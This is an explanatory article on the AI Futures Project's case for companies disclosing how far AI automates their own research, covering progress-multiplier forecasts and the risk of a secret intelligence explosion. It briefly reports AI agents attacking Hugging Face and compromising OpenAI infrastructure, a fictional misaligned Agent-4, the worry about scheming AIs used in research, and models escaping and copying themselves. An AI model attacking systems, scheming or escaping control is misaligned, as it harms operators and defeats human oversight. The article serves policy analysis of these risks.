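# Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project's case for reporting AI research automation

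## What do Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project want AI companies to disclose?

Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. He previously worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI, and called for better transparency from the top AI companies when he left, according to the project's *About Us* page. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely about the industry. The project's first major release was *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast told as a story, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. In July 2026 the project published a successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, about what governments and companies ought to do. In these scenarios and several shorter pieces, Kokotajlo and his colleagues argue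 that AI companies could automate their own research out of public view, and that the public needs to see what is happening inside them.

AI research automation means having AI systems do the research that goes into making better AI models. That research involves thinking of changes to the way a model is trained, writing the code, running experiments on expensive chips, and using the results to decide what to try next. Kokotajlo told the senators that AIs already write almost all the code at frontier companies (those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), and that these companies are starting to train AIs to do the rest of the research too. He guessed that there is about a 50% chance they succeed by the end of 2028. He compared the humans at these companies today to managers with AI employees. After full automation, he said, they would be more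 like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and they would rely on explanations written by AIs to understand what the company was doing.

The worry is that AI systems could speed up research in a feedback loop. The next system would arrive sooner, and if it were a better researcher, the one after it would arrive sooner still. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by this loop. How fast the loop would run is disputed, but internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, is enough to sustain it without any sales. A company could in principle repeat the loop several times with models that nobody outside had ever tried, and Kokotajlo wants to rule this out.

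### Capabilities, goals and safety cases

Kokotajlo wrote an early list of demands, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Time, 2024), with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank. They still disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a few weeks earlier. The list is fairly mild, probably because they were looking for measures that both could support. Each item could be a law or a voluntary commitment.

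The proposed disclosure closest to research automation concerns capabilities still in development. When a company first observes that a model has reached a "novel and major capability", it should tell the public, though it could keep the method secret. It could also report through the US government's AI Safety Institute, which could withhold the company's name. The measure is limited because the company's own safety plan determines what counts as major. A model's ability to do AI research would trigger an announcement only if the plan lists that ability as a threshold and the model crosses it. Without that threshold, the company could automate much of its research without having to tell the public under this measure. Even with it, the public would get a one-time announcement that a model had crossed the threshold, but would not learn how quickly the research went afterwards.

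Ball and Kokotajlo also want companies to publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow. Anthropic had already done so with its "constitution" for Claude, and OpenAI with its Model Spec. Users can then tell whether an odd behavior is intentional, and outsiders can find problems in the published principles. The two men's top reason is the democratic one that people deserve to know what companies are training AI systems to do as those systems spread through the economy and the government.

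Companies would also publish safety cases for their internal models, with trade secrets redacted. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. No regulator would have to approve them. The aim is to let scientists and the public read the reasoning and find flaws in it.

The last item is legal protection for employees who report extreme risks or violations of the law. Ball and Kokotajlo would start from the wording in the final version of SB 1047. This protection would give the public some chance of learning when a company breaks the law or its own commitments, though it wouldn't require the company itself to disclose anything.

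### A promise not to do it in secret

*AI 2027*, published on April 3, 2025, adds nothing to the list, by design. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that it "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo later told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that at each point the story followed the team's best guess about what was most likely to happen next.

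The policy is in a companion piece from the same month, the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which Kokotajlo had kept in draft for about a year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo expects that a company with such a system would try to keep it quiet while using it to build stronger ones. He makes five requests:

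- Chief executives should state publicly that a secret intelligence explosion, if one turns out to be possible, would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to carry one out.
- Once its models reach a certain score on certain benchmarks (standard tests of ability), a company should post a public leaderboard with its best internal results on every capability measure of interest.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers should have access to every model that the company still uses internally. The company would monitor them heavily, and they would look for flaws and do alignment research, which is work on getting AI systems to have the goals their developers intend.
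- The company should publish a safety case, keep it up to date and welcome public comment on it.
- It should encourage its own employees to post their thoughts on the safety case, critical ones included, without vetting the posts first.

Kokotajlo also endorses the proposals he had made with Ball. The details are illustrative. For example, he leaves the benchmark score blank ("such-and-such score"). He calls the whole list his "current stab" and says he is more confident in his diagnosis than in any particular set of policies.

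Still, this is much more than he and Ball had asked for. Their 2024 proposal would have let a company announce a new capability anonymously. A leaderboard lists actual scores under the company's name, so outsiders could follow the trend from one model to the next. Access for researchers goes further, since they could test a model themselves instead of trusting the company's numbers. But neither would show how the company uses the model. A model might score very well on tests of research engineering and yet do little of the company's research, because the staff don't trust it or because a shortage of chips limits the work. Another model with middling scores might have taken over most of the routine work.

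Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI was bad for humanity, because it would intensify a race that somebody careless might win. By 2025 he had concluded that the race was happening anyway. He now favors a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and can watch the people making the hard decisions, while outside scientists study the models and criticize the safety case. Companies would still protect the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model for any purpose.

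### Making the research itself public

Unlike its predecessor, *AI 2040* describes what the AI Futures Project thinks should happen rather than what it expects to happen, according to the project's launch post, so the scenario's policies count as requests. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything), and nobody builds it until 2040.

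A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* reports that the plan's "incremental AI policy wishlist" includes limiting the gap between the models a company uses internally and the ones it offers to everybody else. Kokotajlo had guessed in April 2025 that a new frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. A company could comply with such a limit without reporting anything, by releasing its models sooner or restricting its own use of them, and the public would learn what the models can do by using them.

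The scenario also has Congress pass an "AI Transparency Act of 2027", which changes little, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. An unsigned online summary of *AI 2040*, which is weak evidence, says the Act requires companies to report their model specifications and to limit the gap between internal and external models. If that is right, the imagined law combines one of the 2024 measures with the item from the wishlist, and the authors expect it to achieve little.

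The demand for disclosure is far larger under the international deal, which would require "total research transparency". Nearly all frontier AI research, including the algorithms, code and documentation, would be public more or less immediately. The weights would stay secret, along with much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive material.

The plan separates the datacenters that run finished models for customers from those used to train models and run experiments. In the research datacenters, one database would hold the weights and other secrets, and no human could look at it directly. Another would hold everything else, including the prompts that researchers type and the reasoning that the AIs write out as they work. Anyone could request material from this second database, and whatever left the datacenter would also go into a public record. A cap of about one megabyte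 per second on outgoing data would make it hard to smuggle out the weights, which are enormous files. Members of the public could also buy computing time inside and have the same access as the company's own researchers. They could, for example, run experiments on a half-trained model or watch the measurements during a training run.

The AI Futures Project also considered weaker alternatives to full publication. In "filtered transparency", the researchers and their machines sit inside a security boundary with American and Chinese auditors, and the public sees only reports that both governments have approved, perhaps with redactions. A stricter variant also stops the researchers from leaving or communicating with anyone outside. The project prefers full publication, mainly because many more people could then check the safety cases, even though its own very rough guess is that about 67% of algorithms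 would leak, against 47% with filtering. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* makes the same point about evidence in general, that academics, independent researchers and the public could see what only insiders at the companies see now.

The plan relies on the American and Chinese governments to make every company keep the logs, so OpenAI or Anthropic could not carry it out now on their own. A company that opened its research alone would give its methods to its rivals and get nothing in return.

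### The research speedup

Kokotajlo made two recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, one of which was about disclosure. He asked the senators to "dramatically improve transparency into the AI industry", but his spoken testimony did not list documents or thresholds. As an example, he described the limited investigation of attacks by AI agents. About a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Kokotajlo said they were one of several such groups, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could investigate only one of the incidents and had six days on the premises. Kokotajlo also recommended moving computing power away from the race to automate research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI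 research and development, and suggested 10% as a possible figure.

The *Time* article, the April 2025 post and the spoken testimony do not include a request for companies to publish any figure for how much AI is speeding up their research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues do have a measure for this, the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than it would without. They use it for forecasting in *AI 2027*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has asked for something close to such a figure. It recommends that frontier companies "publicly share information relevant to trends and risks in AI R&D automation", and that Congress legislate for transparency about how companies manage the risks.

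Still, the request is close to things Kokotajlo does say. He closed his testimony with a test of whether the companies are really slowing down, as their leaders have said they should. If they are, he said, the "trendlines of progress" toward automated research will start to turn down at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody outside can apply this test without seeing the trendlines, and capability scores would give only an indirect view because they leave out how a company uses its models. So outsiders would need some public measure of how far research automation has gone and how it is affecting the pace of research, though Kokotajlo did not ask for one in his testimony.

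Under total research transparency, a company's code and experiments would be open to everyone, so outsiders could work out how fast its algorithms were improving. To measure how much AI had sped up that progress, they would still have to estimate how fast the algorithms would have improved without AI, because logs don't record that.

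## What is the AI R&D progress multiplier, and can a company measure it?

The AI research and development (R&D) progress multiplier measures how much AI speeds up a company's algorithmic progress. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' example, a company has a multiplier of 1.5 if it makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would have made in 1.5 weeks without it. A company can't observe the same week both with and without AI, so every multiplier is an estimate, and the estimates relevant to 2026 differ widely.

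### What the multiplier counts

AI gets better when companies use more computing power and when they find better ways to use it. The AI R&D progress multiplier measures how much AI speeds up only the second kind of progress, which accounts for about half of current progress according to *AI 2027*. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement, defines the multiplier by comparing two versions of the leading company, neither of which can add much computing power. In the first, staff use AI as usual. In the second, they can't use any AI from after 2024 to speed up their work on algorithms, though they can still run experiments on AI models and use them for fixed jobs such as generating training data. The multiplier is the number of weeks the second company needs to match one week of progress at the first.

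Those weeks include the days when researchers are waiting for an experiment to finish. So an AI that doubles the speed of coding will give a multiplier well below 2 if coding is only part of the job. The comparison also assumes that the company without AI would have kept hiring on trend. Otherwise, a company could raise its multiplier by firing people, because its smaller staff would be very slow without AI.

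A high multiplier speeds up progress but doesn't remove its limits. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year, and then AI raises the multiplier to 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after another 5 to 10 years, the AI-assisted company hits them after about 18 to 37 days.

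Nor does a multiplier of 10 mean that AI as a whole improves ten times as fast. At one point in the scenario the multiplier reaches 10 while computing power keeps growing at its normal pace. If each normally supplies half of progress, the total is:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

The scenario rounds this to about 5x. By the same calculation, a multiplier of 2 would make total progress 1.5 times as fast as usual, which outsiders could easily mistake for a year of good ordinary progress.

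### The forecasts

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast a multiplier for each of four milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best company engineer, much faster and more cheaply | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best human AI researcher, much faster and more cheaply | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 |
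| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 |

These numbers rest on judgment and very small surveys. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They tried three methods of estimating the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher. Multiplying together a list of guessed speedups gave 417, which they thought was too high. The other two methods, which rely on surveys, gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. Five current or former employees of frontier companies answered one of the surveys, which was about a similar scenario. For another, the authors asked friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, instead of the median. The median of eight answers was 6.25x. The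 forecasts of 250 and 2,000 extrapolate from those eight answers to far beyond the human range.

The forecast of 5 for a superhuman coder comes from the same method that gave 417 for the next milestone. The authors acknowledge that this is a reason to think 5 is too high. They also say 5 may be too low, because a superhuman coder would help somewhat in choosing experiments.

### From 100x coding to 5x research

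Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder would speed up coding by about 100x. By definition it does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. But researchers also wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next, and a superhuman coder wouldn't speed those up much.

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if coding takes up a share p of research time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. The supplement has no measured value of p, but if p were 60%, a 100x speedup in coding would make research 1 / (0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.5x, faster. Making coding instantaneous would hardly add to that, because the other 40% of the work would remain. With the same 100x speedup, coding would have to fill about 81% of research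 time for saved coding time alone to make research 5x faster.

The authors reach 5x another way, by guessing what a company could do if coding were nearly free:

- It could give all its chips to its most valuable project for a while. At present, they guess, a team that went from 20% of the chips to 100% would go only about 1.5x faster, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With instant coding it might go 5x faster. They estimate that this flexibility speeds up research as a whole by 1.5x to 3x.
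- It could redesign experiments to need less computing power (1.2x to 2x).
- It could waste less, by catching bugs before an experiment starts and stopping a run as soon as the result is clear (1.2x to 2x).
- It could run more elaborate experiments that test several variables at once (1.1x to 1.5x).
- Against all this, the AI coders would be copies of one another and would share blind spots (0.8x to 1x).

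Multiplied together, these come to 5.8x, with a 90% range of 3.4x to 10x, which the authors lower to 5x. (In the story itself the figure is 4x.)

Most of this involves getting more out of the chips. The authors guess that five times as many chips would make the team only 1.5x faster. If those chips make experiments run five times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that experiments take up about 42% of the team's time. Coding can't take up more than the remaining 58%, so eliminating it would give a speedup of at most 2.4x. Reaching 5x would require another factor of two from smaller, cleaner and better experiments. That's plausible at a company where, according to the authors, even medium-sized experiments commonly run overnight with nobody watching, but nobody has measured this gain.

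Their direct reply to Amdahl's law is that research isn't a fixed list of tasks. If an AI were brilliant at choosing experiments but useless at carrying them out, and carrying them out took half of researchers' time, the formula would cap the speedup at 2x. Yet the company could beat 2x, because it would learn more from each experiment. The argument is logically right, but it applies less to the superhuman coder than to the later milestones, since the authors expect choosing experiments to be harder to automate than coding.

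Newman (2025) objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that AI research also involves work such as collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and that brilliance at one of these doesn't always make up for slowness at another. Amdahl's law often limits engineers who are trying to speed up a system by as little as 2x, he wrote, so a speedup of 2,000x would require almost every detail of the process to accelerate. One of the forecast's authors replied that the analysis already took bottlenecks into account. Newman then agreed that his objection came mostly from misunderstanding the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is, by definition, better and faster than people at the whole job, so no slow human step remains. In *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he still found the very high speedups hard to accept, but acknowledged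 that his intuition could be wrong.

This moves much of the disagreement from the size of the multiplier to how long it takes to build an AI with no serious weak spot. The supply of chips would still be a limit after that. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that if every researcher worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, progress would be only about 7 times as fast. They start from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that with a tenth of the computing power their research would go 0.6 times as fast. The authors then lower this to 0.4 for frontier companies, on the guess that research there depends more on computing power. (They seem to have made a small slip as well. Their formula gives nearer 8 than 7.)

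### The speedup before full automation

The part of the forecast relevant to 2026 is the multiplier's rise before a superhuman coder exists, which *AI 2027* covers with a separate timelines model. That model starts from a guess that AI was already making algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal ran the model's speedup formula back to 2022 and got a multiplier of about 0.6. Taken literally, this would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down badly in 2022 and that research had sped up by far more than 30% since then. titotal calculated that for the formula to give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the multiplier for a superhuman coder would have to be as low as 1.17.

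That last number shows that the curve joining the present to the milestone was wrong, and the forecasters have since changed it. It doesn't forecast what a superhuman coder would do. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) renamed the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift" and assumed much smaller speedups before coding is fully automated. The old model had assumed that an AI halfway to a superhuman coder would provide half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.3x if the multiplier started at 1.1x and ended at 5x. The project found a bug in how the old model filled in these intermediate values, and said that the bug explained about half of the difference from the new ones. It attributed the other half to its choice of too optimistic a method.

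The old model also assumed that a permanent 2x uplift would make software efficiency grow twice as fast forever, even as improvements became harder to find. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The smaller effect of AI help before that point accounted for about two of those five years, and modeling the chips needed for experiments added about one more.

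### What the 2026 estimates measure

By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had started basing forecasts on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programming alone. The evidence in its update ranges from 1.04x to 4x.

The low end comes from METR, which times experienced open-source developers on real tasks with and without AI. In its early-2025 study, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers who returned from the original study and by 4% for new recruits. These are speedups of about 1.2x and 1.04x, and both uncertainty ranges include no effect. The follow-up covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, according to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*.

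METR thinks the true speedup could be much higher, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were dropping out of the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. In Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR also blames its cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and says it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound.

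The highest estimate comes from Anthropic's April 2026 survey of its own staff, whose answers had a geometric mean of 4x (an average that gives less weight to a few huge answers). They work at a frontier company with its newest models, so they are much closer to the case of interest than METR's volunteers. But they were estimating their own speedup, and METR has found that such estimates by developers can be quite unreliable. The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's staff probably overestimate too.

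The project argues that the growth in these answers is still informative because a constant bias couldn't have raised them from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. This would be more convincing if the surveys were comparable. The 1.25x was a median among people selected from the top 30 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x was a geometric mean. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* describes another Anthropic study from late 2025, which surveyed 132 engineers and found a self-reported boost of 50%. So even in 2025 the company had two figures, 1.25x and 1.5x, from different groups of staff.

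Two personal estimates fall between the extremes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labor, including thinking as well as coding. After weighing all of this evidence, Kokotajlo estimates 2x for coding alone.

None of these figures is a progress multiplier. METR measured time per task, Anthropic's staff reported their own productivity, and Greenblatt's figure covers people's work but not the time they spend waiting for chips. If coding is again 60% of research time and nothing else changes, Kokotajlo's 2x for coding becomes about 1.4x for research as a whole, Anthropic's 4x becomes 1.8x, and METR's 1.2x becomes 1.1x. These figures are closer together, but the difference between 1.1x and 1.8x is still large.

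The estimate of current uplift also has a big effect on forecasts. In its simplest model, the AI Futures Project assumes that the part of coding uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate, and Kokotajlo's median guess is every five months. He puts full automation of coding at an uplift of 20x. Reaching that would take about 21 months from 2x, 13 months from Anthropic's 4x, and 33 months from METR's 1.2x.

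### Why nobody observes the comparison

A company with full access to its own records would know much more than METR does, but it still couldn't look up its multiplier, because there is no version of the company without AI to compare it with. It could ban AI for half of its teams and compare them with the rest, but that would slow its work during a race, and many staff would probably object, as METR's developers did. The teams without AI would also still use code and ideas that the other teams had produced with AI. The definition also requires a workforce that followed the old hiring trend, which the company may no longer have.

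The pace of progress itself is easier to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes tracking how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach the same test score. If it needs half as much as last year, its efficiency has doubled. This is close to what Kokotajlo and his colleagues mean by algorithmic progress, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI, because the company may also have hired more people and bought more chips.

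Steady progress wouldn't prove that AI is contributing little, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a company may need more automation just to maintain its current pace. If good ideas are becoming twice as hard to find, a company with a multiplier of 2 would appear not to have sped up. In the Senate, Kokotajlo proposed checking whether the trendlines of progress are turning down. That test would catch a slowdown but couldn't separate AI's contribution from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

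### What a published figure would have to specify

Suppose a company announced that AI had made its staff 4x faster. If that meant coding, and coding were 60% of research time, algorithmic progress would be about 1.8x as fast and total progress about 1.4x. If it meant algorithmic progress, total progress would be 2.5x as fast. To be usable, the announcement would have to include at least the following:

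- What became faster: coding, all research labor, algorithmic progress or total progress.
- What the company is comparing it with. "Without AI" could mean no AI at all, the tools of 2024 or last year's model. The company should also say whether it assumes the same staff and chips in both cases.
- Which model the staff were using, and when. Anthropic started using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced the model, so a figure for the best public model can be out of date.
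- How it got the number. For a survey, this means the exact question, how many people answered, how the company chose them and which average it used. It should then repeat the same survey, so that a rise can't come from a change in the sample.
- A range, with the main reasons why the true figure might lie outside it.
- How researchers divide their time between coding, other work and waiting for experiments. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting this with time-tracking software, although the company would have to deal with the privacy problems. It would replace the 60% in the calculations above with a real number.

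The company should publish its estimate of the multiplier alongside its gains in computing efficiency and any changes in its headcount and research computing power. Outsiders could then check whether a reported rise in the multiplier came with faster progress, and whether extra people or chips might explain that progress.

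## Why would an intelligence explosion be hidden, and what would be the harm?

Kokotajlo wants companies to publish this kind of information because of what he expects to happen if they don't. He gave his reasons in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the AI Futures Project essay that also contains his five requests. They come to five claims:

1. AI may soon automate AI research.
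2. A company that got this far could hide it from the public, and would want to.
3. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the systems were safe.
4. They would probably miss the fact that the systems were misaligned (had goals or constraints other than the intended ones).
5. If the systems were aligned after all, a similarly small group would have unprecedented power.

The argument needs all of the first three claims but only one of the last two. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) made a similar case the same month in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for the safety organization Apollo Research. They worried that companies might unknowingly use scheming AIs for research, and that power might build up where nobody outside could see it.

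### The secret in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how this might happen at a fictional leading AI company, OpenBrain, whose models are called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. It cites the danger that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, but the company also wants to concentrate on its own research.

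| 2027 | Progress multiplier | OpenBrain's best public model | Who knows about its best internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3x | Agent-1 | Agent-2: the team, company leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, Chinese spies |
| June | 10x | Agent-1 | Agent-3: company insiders, the President and his advisers, one remaining spy |
| August | 25x | Agent-3-mini | Agent-3: also close US allies, who get limited access |
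| September | 50x | Agent-3-mini | Agent-4: company insiders; Beijing has heard of the plans |

At 50x, the company makes about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week.

The secrecy is only partial. In July, after rivals release models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. The public can then use an AI that is better than OpenBrain's typical employee, but people don't learn about Agent-4 until October, when a whistleblower leaks an internal memo about its apparent misalignment to the *New York Times*.

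In May, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, doesn't know about a model that OpenBrain has kept inside the company. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the institute before deployment, but it defined "deployment" as external release only. Real laws needn't have this gap. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release.

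### How soon could AI automate the research?

In the Senate, Kokotajlo put the chance that companies automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Two months later, in the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he called full automation in 2027 slightly more likely than not. He also put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert at more than 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of such an explosion at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

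Erdil said that he and Kokotajlo differ mainly in how much they believe in a "software-only singularity", in which the feedback loop runs on a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data from the real world. For a real explosion, the loop has to keep going through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it slows down, giving the company something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that it will. Kokotajlo answered that progress will probably accelerate a lot once AIs do all the research, and that present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than humans do, will then disappear fairly quickly. He acknowledged some uncertainty about the acceleration.

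The best evidence on the early part of the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal performance data, staffing figures and employee interviews. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method of analyzing the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4x with other companies' models included.

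Even the central estimate does little to settle the disagreement with Erdil, because Anthropic's supply of chips wasn't fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for experiments, since untested ideas are of little use. After accounting for those extra chips, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If he's right, Anthropic's experience is weaker evidence that the loop could run on software alone.

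Kokotajlo's argument requires only a substantial chance of early automation, and 20% is substantial. Erdil's view is a stronger objection to the claim about secrecy. A company might be able to hide an intelligence explosion that lasted six months. But if automation arrives gradually and depends on buying ever more chips, the company would have to keep it secret for years while raising money from investors who want to know what they are funding.

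### Could a company keep it quiet?

Kokotajlo expects company leaders to have three motives for secrecy. They would fear a public backlash, they would worry that rivals would race harder to catch up, and privately they might fear that somebody would shut them down. His precedent is the Manhattan Project, which hid from Congress partly because its leaders feared losing their funding. (It failed to hide from the Soviet Union.)

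He also thinks AI makes secrets easier to keep, because a company with AGI needs fewer humans. He gives the examples of two recent secret Google projects that needed more people, Dragonfly (a censored search engine for China) and Maven (a Pentagon contract). Employees leaked both projects and protested against them. AIs doing such work don't talk to people from other companies at parties, and their employer can read everything they write.

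Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the White House about the secret project because whistleblowers could still expose it. A president who first learned about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. If he had already agreed to help protect it from China, he would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

Secrecy would be hard if AGI had to learn continually from millions of conversations with customers, because the company would have to release it to them. Kokotajlo concedes this, but he expects secrecy to be feasible if AGI arrives in the next few years. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, but it can do so without a public release because it trains the model on data generated by earlier versions and on recordings of paid workers doing long tasks.

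The better objection is that commercial pressure pushes companies to release their models. They need revenue, and a rival's release can make an unreleased model worthless as a product. In 2026, OpenAI released Astra even though doing so meant giving up a competitive advantage. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, as calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it wasn't generally available. Sottiaux added that it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months.

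Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects this pressure to release models to weaken. Releasing a model requires safeguards against misuse, a user interface, legal review, arrangements with cloud companies, and extra training in skills the company's own research doesn't need, such as making slides. All this work slows down the next model. Releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens another group of jobs. And a company that thinks it is close to superintelligence has less to gain from selling today's model.

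The same delay also matters more as research gets faster. Suppose the public hears of a new capability after six months, the middle of Kokotajlo's three-to-nine-month range. The public is then nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress behind if the multiplier is 1.5, and five years behind if it is 10.

### Withheld models and hidden ones

By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

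This is strong evidence that companies withhold models from public use, but much weaker evidence that they conceal the models' existence or capabilities. As Mills points out, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. In these cases the companies demonstrated the capability publicly before they released the model.

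Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months was about announcements, so a long wait for a release doesn't confirm it. The one clear interval, Anthropic's six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview, is shorter. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Kokotajlo counts from when the capability first exists, which could be well before staff start using the finished model. Still, nothing public in 2026 shows a company hiding a major capability for nine months, though there would be no public evidence of one that was successfully hidden.

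Companies have been less open about how much these models speed up their research. Anthropic let METR see the evidence but redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, which is one of the motives Kokotajlo predicted. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report also differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher.

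So today's companies seem unlikely to keep the automation of AI research completely secret. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". More plausibly, the public would know that automation was happening but not that the speedup had gone from 2x to 10x, which is close to the situation in *AI 2027* after July.

### A few dozen judges

Kokotajlo expects that only a few dozen people would have the job of finding out whether the latest AIs were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and some executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. In his examples, this second group would have to decide whether to spend a lot of time and money retraining a system so that humans can follow its thoughts, if that would make it less powerful. They would also have to decide whether AIs' complaints of mistreatment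 mean anything, and whom the company should tell if the AIs' research reaches a politically awkward conclusion.

Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. A small group did the calculations and decided that it was safe. Kokotajlo expects arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, but with "fewer calculations and more speculation". He doubts that the White House would bring in many outside experts, because each one would add to the risk of a leak.

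This doesn't describe 2026 very well. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Outsiders have also disagreed with a company's own conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

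But the companies chose to let METR in, and they could stop. The outsiders are also too few to enlarge the group much. Kokotajlo is forecasting what happens when the stakes rise and security tightens. In *AI 2027*, new security rules push out some foreign staff and people sympathetic to AI safety, the latter because they might become whistleblowers.

### Would they miss a misaligned system?

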